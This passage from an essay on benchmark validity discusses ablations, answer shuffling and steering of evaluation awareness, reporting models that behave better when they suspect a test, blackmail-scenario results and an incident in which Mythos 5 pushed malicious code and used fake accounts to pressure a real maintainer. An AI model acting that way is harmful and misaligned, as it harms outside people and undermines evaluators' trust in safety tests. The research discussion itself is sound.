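If the score falls to 35 instead, the model has lost 45 of its 55 points. This is strong evidence that length matters, but it doesn't show that reasoning is irrelevant. Students need light as well as knowledge of history to do well on a history exam, so dimming the lights might also lower the average mark from 80 to 35, but that wouldn't show that the exam measures lighting.

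To find out whether reasoning has a role, the researcher also has to change the reasoning. She could weaken it in a copy of the model, confirm this independently, and run both versions of the benchmark on the copy:

| | Original options | Equal-length options |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80 | 35 |
| Weakened copy, if reasoning also matters | 65 | 28 |
| Weakened copy, if reasoning has no role | 80 | 35 |

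She also needs to check whether rewriting the options lowered the score in some other way, such as by making the wording clumsy. As a control, she can rewrite them just as heavily but keep the correct option the longest. If the model still scores 80, clumsy wording didn't cause the drop.

A small drop can also be misleading, because the model may choose by length whenever that works and reason only when it doesn't. The intervention would then lower its score only to 74, even if choosing by length had produced most of its original answers.

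### Changing the order and format of answers

Shuffling the answer options is a particularly clean manipulation because it changes only their order. Sühr and colleagues list sensitivity to answer order among the known threats to benchmarks.

The average score can hide this sensitivity. Imagine a model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and picks option A on the rest. Its score depends on where the right answers are:

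| Position of the right answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over A, B, C and D | 60 + 40 × 0.25 = 70 |
| 40% at A, among the questions it doesn't know | 60 + 40 × 0.40 = 76 |
| Always at A | 60 + 40 × 1 = 100 |
| Always at D | 60 + 40 × 0 = 60 |

When the right answers are spread evenly across the options, the model's preference for A does no better than random guessing, so the average score looks normal. But moving all the right answers from D to A raises the score by 40 points. Position affects the score in addition to knowledge, since the model would still score higher if it knew more.

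The required answer format can also be an extra cause of a score. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require structured answers, such as JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and letting models retry, which would show how much of a low score comes from formatting. Format can have a large effect, as with the newer models' lead on ARC when the prompt lists the options.

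A habit of picking the same answer can replace extraversion as the cause of an extraversion score on a personality questionnaire. These questionnaires often include reversed items, such as "I tend to be quiet" alongside "I am talkative". If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both, the second answer is reverse-scored as 2, so its average is 3. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages are also near the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample, so this model would look quite human. But reversing the meaning of an item should reverse the answer. If it never does, the answers come from a habit of picking 4, and the score doesn't measure extraversion.

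### Recognising the test

Some tests measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. For example, researchers may put a model in an invented company where it could blackmail someone, and count how often it does. The attribute they want to measure is the model's tendency to do such things in real use. A model that recognises the scenario as a test might behave well for that reason alone.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness, meaning here a model's internal representation that someone is testing it. Anthropic withheld full results from three families of such scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because of it. In a passage Willison quotes from the system card (the developer's report on a model), Anthropic explains that the model often mentioned being tested, and that the company doesn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations.

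Researchers can't remove a model's awareness that it is being tested by rewriting a few words, because almost anything about a scenario may reveal that it is a test. Many therefore steer the model during the test, along a direction from texts about evaluation to texts about real use. If the model then behaves worse, this awareness may have been improving its score.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such a direction in six open models, using 16 pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Given an ordinary chat message and a test question, the direction in each model's best layer ranked the chat message as more like real use over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

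But this ranking hardly predicted whether the models' answers mentioned being tested. On an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the direction and statements about being tested stayed below 0.19. Random directions predicted these statements about as well. Either the statements are a poor sign of awareness, or the direction partly captures something else, such as the style of test questions. Pushing the models along the direction towards evaluation did make their answers mention evaluation more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Very strong pushes made one model return empty answers.

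These experiments show that steering can change how much a model talks about testing, but to judge a benchmark's validity we need to know whether steering changes the score. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's steering made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention evaluation less and sometimes misbehave more. *Balancing rigor and utility* discusses a case in which the misalignment rate rose from 0% to 8%. If the 8% reflects behaviour in real use, the original 0% was misleading. But a rate of 0% can only rise, so any disturbance to the model could have caused the increase.

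Suppressing awareness had milder effects on Claude Opus 4.6. It modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations, according to the system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than its scores suggest. Or reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also reason this way with real users.

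On the second explanation, awareness contributes to the tendency that the test is meant to measure. If a model refuses suspicious requests because they look like tests, and real criminals' requests look the same, it will refuse those too. Steering would then remove part of that tendency. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to know how often the model suspects a test when real people ask for help with misuse.

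*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness changed compliance with harmful requests by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the model. So subtracting a fixed amount for awareness from every model's score wouldn't correct a leaderboard.

In one case, researchers knew the right answer in advance. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often during evaluation than in real use. When they steered it with a direction taken from the model before this training, it behaved during evaluation as it would in real use. Steering can therefore recover a hidden difference in behaviour. But they had trained this difference into the model, and the habit was harmless. The effect of evaluation awareness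 on blackmail may be harder to separate from the effects of other factors.

### The book on the shelf

A team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tried Anthropic's method on the open model GLM-5 in a blackmail scenario. As a control, they also steered the model with directions that should have been unrelated to evaluation. One came from the difference between "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top shelf". Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that this direction changed the blackmail rate about as much as one meant to suppress awareness of being evaluated.

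General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because the team monitored its scores on mathematics and on using software tools, and because the effect depended on which way they pushed along the bookshelf direction. Pushing towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, but when they pushed towards the top shelf, the model often said that it was in an evaluation, and it didn't blackmail anyone.

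This is a serious problem for any argument that concludes awareness was driving the score just because steering against awareness changed the score. However, the bookshelf direction also changed how often the model talked about evaluation. It may have affected blackmail by changing awareness, which would make it a bad control and mean that awareness could still be the cause. Or both directions may have changed some third thing, such as how seriously the model took the story, and this explanation predicts the same blackmail rates.

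Other results from GLM-5 make it less likely that awareness alone explains the effects of steering. Blackmail sometimes rose and then fell as the steering got stronger. Steering along some directions made the model talk less about evaluation and also made it misbehave less in the runs where it didn't mention evaluation. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real effect of awareness, but advises caution about safety claims based on steering.

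Random directions may be a weaker control than sentences about books. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and most random directions probably have little effect on anything the model uses, whereas the difference between two real sentences is more likely to affect something it does use. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations to control whether models refuse requests, rotations in a plane of two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. If an awareness direction has a larger effect than random directions but not a larger effect than the direction from sentences about books, it has outperformed only the weaker control.

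A better test would use many unrelated sentence pairs and measure awareness separately under each. If blackmail goes down whenever awareness goes up, whichever sentences the direction came from, awareness is a plausible cause. If blackmail changes just as much when awareness stays the same, something else is responsible. The results from Heidari and colleagues suggest that what a model says is not a good enough measure of awareness.

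Researchers can also change awareness by editing the prompt instead of the activations. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness disappeared, even in capable models, when researchers removed prompt instructions that encouraged the model to think about its own thinking. Removing these instructions also has side effects, but they probably differ from those of steering. If it changed the blackmail rate by about as much as steering did, awareness would be a much more convincing explanation.

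### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, with its usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off.

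Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", as if he were part of the exercise. If it attacked only because it thought he was simulated, the attack would be weak evidence that it was willing to harm real people. To test whether this was the reason, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary of past work that the model relies on during long tasks. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and separately asked it about the situation.

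The separate questions were an independent check on the manipulation. After about four additions, most of Mythos 5's answers were that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, the model still continued the attack in every run.

When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The constant 100% attack rate therefore doesn't mean that nothing could stop the model. The prohibition lowered the rate, but information about who would be harmed did not.

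These results suggest that belief in a simulation didn't cause the attack, but they don't rule it out, because the model answered the questions in one run and attacked in another. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, despite the 16 additions, Mythos 5 increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated as it went on with the task. So the additions changed the belief at the start but did not hold it fixed, and it may have returned by the time the model attacked.

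They suspect that the causation partly ran the other way, with the model concluding that the maintainer was simulated because this allowed it to finish the task. They compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about whether he was real, and all of them favored the conclusion that he wasn't. When asked directly, Mythos 5 cited as evidence, in 90% of its answers, a file in his project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files too. If they are right, the model's belief that it was in a simulation was partly an effect of the tendency that the test should detect, and evaluators shouldn't discount the attack because of that belief.

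Awareness of being tested may have improved other models' scores. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. The scores alone can't settle this, but steering Opus 5.5 against awareness might, if steering it equally strongly in unrelated directions didn't change its behaviour.

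### Is it easier to discredit a test?

Interventions seem to discredit tests more readily than they establish them. A researcher can discredit a reasoning test by finding one irrelevant change that moves the score, but to establish that reasoning causes the score, she has to change the reasoning itself, and nobody is sure how. Sühr and colleagues borrow a phrase from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted researchers' tests to put theories in "grave danger." Shuffling a benchmark's answer options puts it in some danger, but if the score doesn't change, that rules out only one of many rival explanations.

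The claim is right about manipulations of the test itself. Shuffling a question clearly doesn't change its meaning, so if the model changes its answer, we can conclude that order matters without knowing anything about the model's internals. But this usually shows only that order affects the score in addition to the attribute. To show that order drives the score instead of the attribute, the researcher still has to vary the attribute and find that the score doesn't change.

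The advantage mostly disappears when she steers activations instead. She then has to show that she changed awareness and little else, which is as hard as showing that an ablation changed reasoning and little else. The bookshelf result illustrates this risk. A fat-handed intervention, which changes other things besides its target, can make a good test look bad as easily as the reverse.

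## Must an attribute exist as a part of the network?

Researchers have found causes of particular steps in a model's reasoning, such as getting from Dallas to Texas, but no component or direction that works as a general reasoning ability. On the causal account, GSM8K measures reasoning only if models have such an ability. Models may not have one, or researchers may have been looking for the wrong kind of thing.

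### Freiesleben's objections

Freiesleben argues that no one can currently defend the claim that language models meet condition (a). He thinks reasoning in people is at least plausibly connected to biological and cognitive mechanisms, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond answering questions the way a good reasoner would. He puts the burden of proof on defenders of the causal account because inferring a hidden attribute from behaviour requires particularly strong evidence.

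They could appeal to experiments on model internals. Freiesleben again replies that the mechanisms found so far are too narrow. He would want robust mappings between internal structures and the whole pattern of behaviour we associate with reasoning. The experiments on reasoning benchmarks haven't established such mappings, so this objection remains unanswered for now.

Defenders could also accept that models have no such attributes and that no benchmark measures their capabilities. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe, predict and evaluate what models do, whether or not the constructs are real. They do help, but that doesn't count against the causal account. Socioeconomic status is also a useful variable, even though Borsboom says we index it rather than measure it. Someone who holds the causal account could still call a model good at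 reasoning as a summary of its scores, as long as she didn't use that ability to explain the scores.

Finally, defenders could say that a capability is nothing more than the corresponding behaviour. Condition (a) is then easy to satisfy, but condition (b) fails, because one behaviour generally doesn't cause another. A model's answers to questions about other people's beliefs may correlate with its answers to logic puzzles, but they don't cause those answers. Freiesleben argues that without causation, we are left with a web of statistical relations, which the nomological account already offered. This is the hardest of his objections to answer.

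### A network with hundreds of predictions

Freiesleben would start from a theory and then build the benchmarks. His example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number series, form its bottom level. Broad capabilities, such as reasoning and working memory, form the middle level, and a general factor is at the top. A model's reasoning score is a weighted average of its scores on the reasoning tasks. The theory also predicts how that score should relate to others. Reasoning should correlate with working memory, while Freiesleben's example network treats it as independent of emotional intelligence. Kearns worked in the opposite order in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, deriving the capabilities from the data, and he recommends that future work test factors taken from theory.

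Suppose the scores of many models correlate as in the table below, and each of the three tests correlates at 0.85 with the logarithm of model size. We can then calculate how the scores correlate among models of equal size:

correlation at equal size = (raw correlation − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²)

| Scores | Prediction | Raw correlation | At equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and working memory | Positive | 0.90 | 0.64 |
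| Reasoning and emotional intelligence | About zero | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The raw correlations seem to contradict the theory strongly, in large part because large models do better on everything. At equal size, the pattern is closer to the prediction. The remaining correlation of 0.28 might mean that the emotional intelligence test requires some reasoning, or that a theory of human abilities doesn't quite fit language models. Freiesleben admits that there is no simple way to decide. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is less mature than the theory.

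Borsboom objected that psychology has no theory detailed enough for such a network to pick out one attribute. Freiesleben answers that the fault may lie in psychological practice, because it is hard to give the same people tests of many constructs. A language model can take as many tests as researchers write, so researchers can check many more predicted correlations. For example, years of schooling might match intelligence on two predicted correlations but is unlikely to match it on two hundred.

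He also answers the claim that correlations are not enough. If reasoning does cause the scores, it should also produce systematic correlations, so getting them wrong counts against a theory. If nothing causes the scores in this way, a good match still gives us some justification for using the vocabulary of human psychology. The first point needs qualifying, because a real cause can leave no correlation, as with the metre stick and the rods of equal length.

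The laws in a nomological network can describe the effects of interventions as well as correlations, which makes the nomological account even stronger. For example, one law could be that damaging a model's ability to hold intermediate results lowers its scores on both word problems and seating puzzles. A network with many such laws would contain most of the evidence that a realist, who thinks the attribute has to be real, could ask for. The realist and a defender of the nomological account would still disagree about whether the network describes something in the model.

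### Existence without a location

Borsboom and colleagues' 2004 definition requires an attribute to exist, but not to be in any particular place. For example, the temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of its molecules' motion, and no single molecule has a temperature. The heat of the gas makes the mercury in a thermometer rise, but a physicist who removed the molecules one at a time would never find one that was responsible.

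Reasoning could similarly be a high-level variable that depends on many components. Causal abstraction makes this idea precise by letting one variable in a simple causal model correspond to a large set of activations.

However, not every total has a definite effect, as the cholesterol example showed. Temperature is different, since the thermometer shows the same reading whether a flame or friction heated the gas to that point. So a realist should expect different ways of changing reasoning to have matching effects. Suppose two components, A and B, determine a model's reasoning, which in turn affects two tests:

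reasoning = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × B

first score = 0.8 × reasoning + error

second score = 0.6 × reasoning + error

| Intervention | Fall in reasoning | Fall in first score | Fall in second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower A by 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Lower B by 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Lower B by 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The two scores always fall in the ratio 4 to 3, and they would do so even if A mattered much more than B. If lowering A mostly affected the first score and lowering B mostly affected the second, "reasoning" would just be a name for the pair. A constant ratio doesn't prove that "reasoning" is more than a name, because damage to the model's fluency might also produce one. The researcher would also need tests whose scores should not change, such as a quiz about capitals.

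### Different mechanisms in different models

A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, although they have no working part in common. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. In psychology, two views of how the mind relates to the brain disagree about whether mental states can be realised in this way. Identity theory holds that a mental state is a certain physical state. Supervenience theory holds that two people can't differ mentally without differing physically, but allows them to share a mental state while their physical states differ. Rogier Kievit translated both views into statistical models of psychological and physical measurements. According to *Statistical models for reductive theories*, a summary from the psychometrics graduate school IOPS, he concluded that supervenience agrees better with both theory and data.

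In the example above, one model might have 8 units of A and 2 of B, and another might have 2 units of A and 8 of B. Both have 5 units of reasoning and the same expected scores. A researcher who compared only the strength of A across many models might find hardly any relation to the scores. So the failure to find the same "reasoning heads" in every model is not evidence that reasoning doesn't exist. (Some attributes might not be inside any single model. Borsboom and colleagues allow for attributes that describe only differences within a population.)

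This reply can make condition (a) too easy to satisfy. If whatever produces a high GSM8K score counts as that model's version of reasoning, no experiment could show that reasoning is absent. This would repeat Sofia's mistake. The realist has to say in advance what the attribute does. For example, it might store an intermediate result, keep it through other steps and use it correctly later, whatever the topic. A model that had memorised the answers would have nothing that does this.

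The realist replies therefore rebut the argument that reasoning doesn't exist because nobody has located it. But they don't provide the evidence that Freiesleben demands. An attribute could be spread over many components, or differ from model to model, but that possibility is no reason to think that the attribute is there.

### What a model would do if it tried

Another approach treats an ability as a disposition, defined by what something would do under certain conditions. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if, under some suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They count a model as trying to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding, and they don't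 assume that the model has a will.

Their main example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. He might get every vase right because he has seen them all before with their labels, or because he is sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Either way, he has not shown that he can detect forgeries.

To rule out such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest a test. The output should change when we change something relevant to the task, and stay the same when we change something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 when the prompt includes the question "What is 23 + 34?":

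| What the model is doing | Answer with 24 instead of 23 | Answer with "plus" instead of "+" |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 58 | 57 |
| Following an instruction to say 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Following an instruction to pick a random number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 |

Only a model that is adding passes both parts. An attempt doesn't have to be correct, so a model that consistently answered one too low would still count as trying. The evaluator discards the outputs that aren't attempts and checks how often the rest are right. If we ignore lucky answers, a benchmark score then has two factors:

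score = share of problems attempted × success rate when attempting

A model that attempts 80 of 100 problems and solves 72 scores 72, but it solves 90% of the problems it attempts. If steering made it attempt 95 problems at the same success rate, its score would rise to about 86 without any change in its ability. We would expect this if Hong and colleagues' direction only switches a model into a mode of answering. Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction between attempting and ability to explain training that makes models refuse harmful requests. Such training mostly changes what the models try to do and leaves the ability in place. The ability would also remain behind a perfect content filter, even though users would never see it.

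### Does the ability cause the success?

In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to make them sleep. Saying that a model does well on GSM8K because it would solve such problems if it tried explains almost as little. If reasoning ability were only a disposition to succeed on GSM8K, the score would be an estimate of the disposition, not an effect of it. This isn't an objection to Harding and Sharadin, who are explaining what it means to have a capability. But a defender of the causal account can't establish condition (b) just by adopting their definition.

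Defining reasoning ability as a broader disposition, one that also includes succeeding at seating puzzles and logic problems, looks more promising. We could identify the ability from those tasks and then predict the GSM8K score, and the prediction could be wrong. But as Freiesleben pointed out, success at seating puzzles still doesn't cause success at word problems. If anything causes both, it is whatever in the weights disposes the model to succeed, which philosophers call the causal basis of the disposition. For example, a glass breaks because of how its atoms hold together, and calling it fragile means that something of that sort is true of it.

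The same disposition can have different bases. Suppose two models can add any pair of two-digit numbers, one by working out the sums with carrying and the other by having stored the answers to all 8,100. Harding and Sharadin say that someone who had memorised every Ming vase could fairly be said to detect forgeries. By that standard both models can add two-digit numbers, and no test of two-digit sums will tell them apart, but an intervention will. If we stop the first model from carrying from the units to the tens, it gets 3,645 of the sums wrong, whereas deleting one stored answer from the second model makes it get one sum wrong.

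Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can't distinguish between capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. They add that finding the best explanation of an output may require interventions on a model's representations, so their view is less of an alternative to looking inside the network than it first appears. The disposition explains success only as far as we can say something about its basis.

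### Interventions as evidence for an interpretation

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka use Kane's procedure to ask what we may conclude from a score, without first establishing what exists inside the model. If the evidence for an assumption is weak, researchers narrow the conclusion.

One of their case studies is ImageNet, a benchmark on which models classify photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set with the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. So we can't conclude that a model's error rate on ImageNet will hold for other photographs, though we can be more confident that the better models on ImageNet will also be better elsewhere.

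Freiesleben and Zezulka don't discuss interventions on model internals, but they understand evidence broadly enough to include them. Suppose someone concludes from GSM8K scores that one model reasons better than another. They are assuming that the difference in scores isn't due to a difference in arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues' edit, which impaired arithmetic but left logic nearly intact, is evidence against that assumption. The conclusion might then have to be limited to reasoning and arithmetic together.

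Freiesleben objects that the inferential account doesn't tell us enough about what "reasoning" means. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, answers that many practical arguments don't need the word. A law firm that wants to know whether an AI product will write good memos can check each step of the inference from benchmark scores to memo quality, whether or not the underlying model reasons.

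Reynolds warns that well-supported steps don't always connect. A benchmark may test a model on texts it is given, while the firm uses a product that searches for texts, and its lawyers review the results. Both studies may be sound, and the firm may still learn nothing about its memos from the benchmark. Knowing how a system works also doesn't replace testing it. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

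In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Zhicheng Lin argues that different claims require different evidence. A psychologist who uses a model to classify texts needs to show that it classifies them accurately and reliably. Someone who takes a score as evidence about the model itself, for instance that it understands other people's beliefs, also needs evidence that the score reflects this construct, and experiments that rule out effects of the testing conditions. Lin requires evidence about internal processes only for the most ambitious claim, that a model helps to explain human cognition. So the "causal" half of the framework is mostly about well-controlled experiments, though Lin mentions ablation as a way to isolate a mechanism.

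Researchers can learn a lot from controlled changes to a test, without opening the network. Lin describes a test of whether models recognise a faux pas, on which LLaMA2-70B outperformed both humans and GPT-4. The model tended to assume that characters didn't know things, which happened to give the right answers. When researchers added stories that implied a character did know, it failed to adjust. But this kind of test would not have exposed the model that had stored all the two-digit sums, so Lin's middle level seems too lenient if the claim is about what produces the answers.

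Lin also recommends replacing human constructs with computational analogues, which keep a construct's theoretical role without assuming a human mechanism. An analogue of introspection, for example, would be a model's capacity to monitor, control and accurately report on its own activations. This would also help the realist, because researchers would define what the attribute does before looking for it.

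### What would count as finding the attribute?

Freiesleben and realists disagree about how much we need to know about the inside of a model before we can say that reasoning causes its scores. Freiesleben doesn't require reasoning to be in one place, and realists don't claim that it is.

Suppose researchers defined the job that reasoning does, found what does that job in several unrelated models, and weakened it in several ways. If scores on word problems, seating puzzles and logic fell in the same ratio each time, while scores on a quiz about capitals stayed the same, Freiesleben should accept that the causal account works for language models. Realists should change their minds if careful attempts kept producing different ratios across many models, after researchers had ruled out backups. "Reasoning" would then seem to be a single name for several things, like "impaired concentration", and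 GSM8K could be a valid measure of at most some of them.

The crucial question for the dispositional view is whether trying and succeeding are separable inside the network. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking for an internal correlate of trying. If steering along some direction changed how many problems a model attempted but not its success rate on those it attempted, that would be good evidence that the two factors of the score correspond to different things in the model. If every intervention that changed one factor also changed the other, the distinction might only be a convenient way to sort outputs.

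### Is prediction enough?

Someone who only wants to choose between existing models often doesn't need to know what causes a test's scores. Lin reports on a test that measures the positive or negative associations a model has with 5,000 neutral words. Its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of the texts that models wrote. A publisher who wants cheerful stories could use this test without knowing why it works. But the cause matters to a developer who wants to make a model more cheerful, because training on the 5,000 words might improve the test score without making the model's stories less gloomy.

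Defenders of the nomological account should therefore worry if a dense network passed all its checks on existing models and then failed whenever developers changed their training methods. Freiesleben could revise the network after each failure, but he would have no warning of the next one. Realists should worry if a network correctly predicted the scores of new kinds of models, and even the effects of ablations and fine-tuning, but nobody could find a variable that acted as reasoning. They could still insist there must be some cause, but identifying it would no longer help anyone predict what a model will do.

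Defenders of the inferential account could accept either result as evidence, so neither would refute the account. They would have to revise their view if interpretations well supported by every other source of evidence kept failing until someone identified the cause. The test for Lin's framework is whether models that behave alike in controlled experiments also behave alike in use. If internal differences often made such models behave differently in use, Lin should ask for evidence about mechanisms well before anyone makes claims about human cognition.
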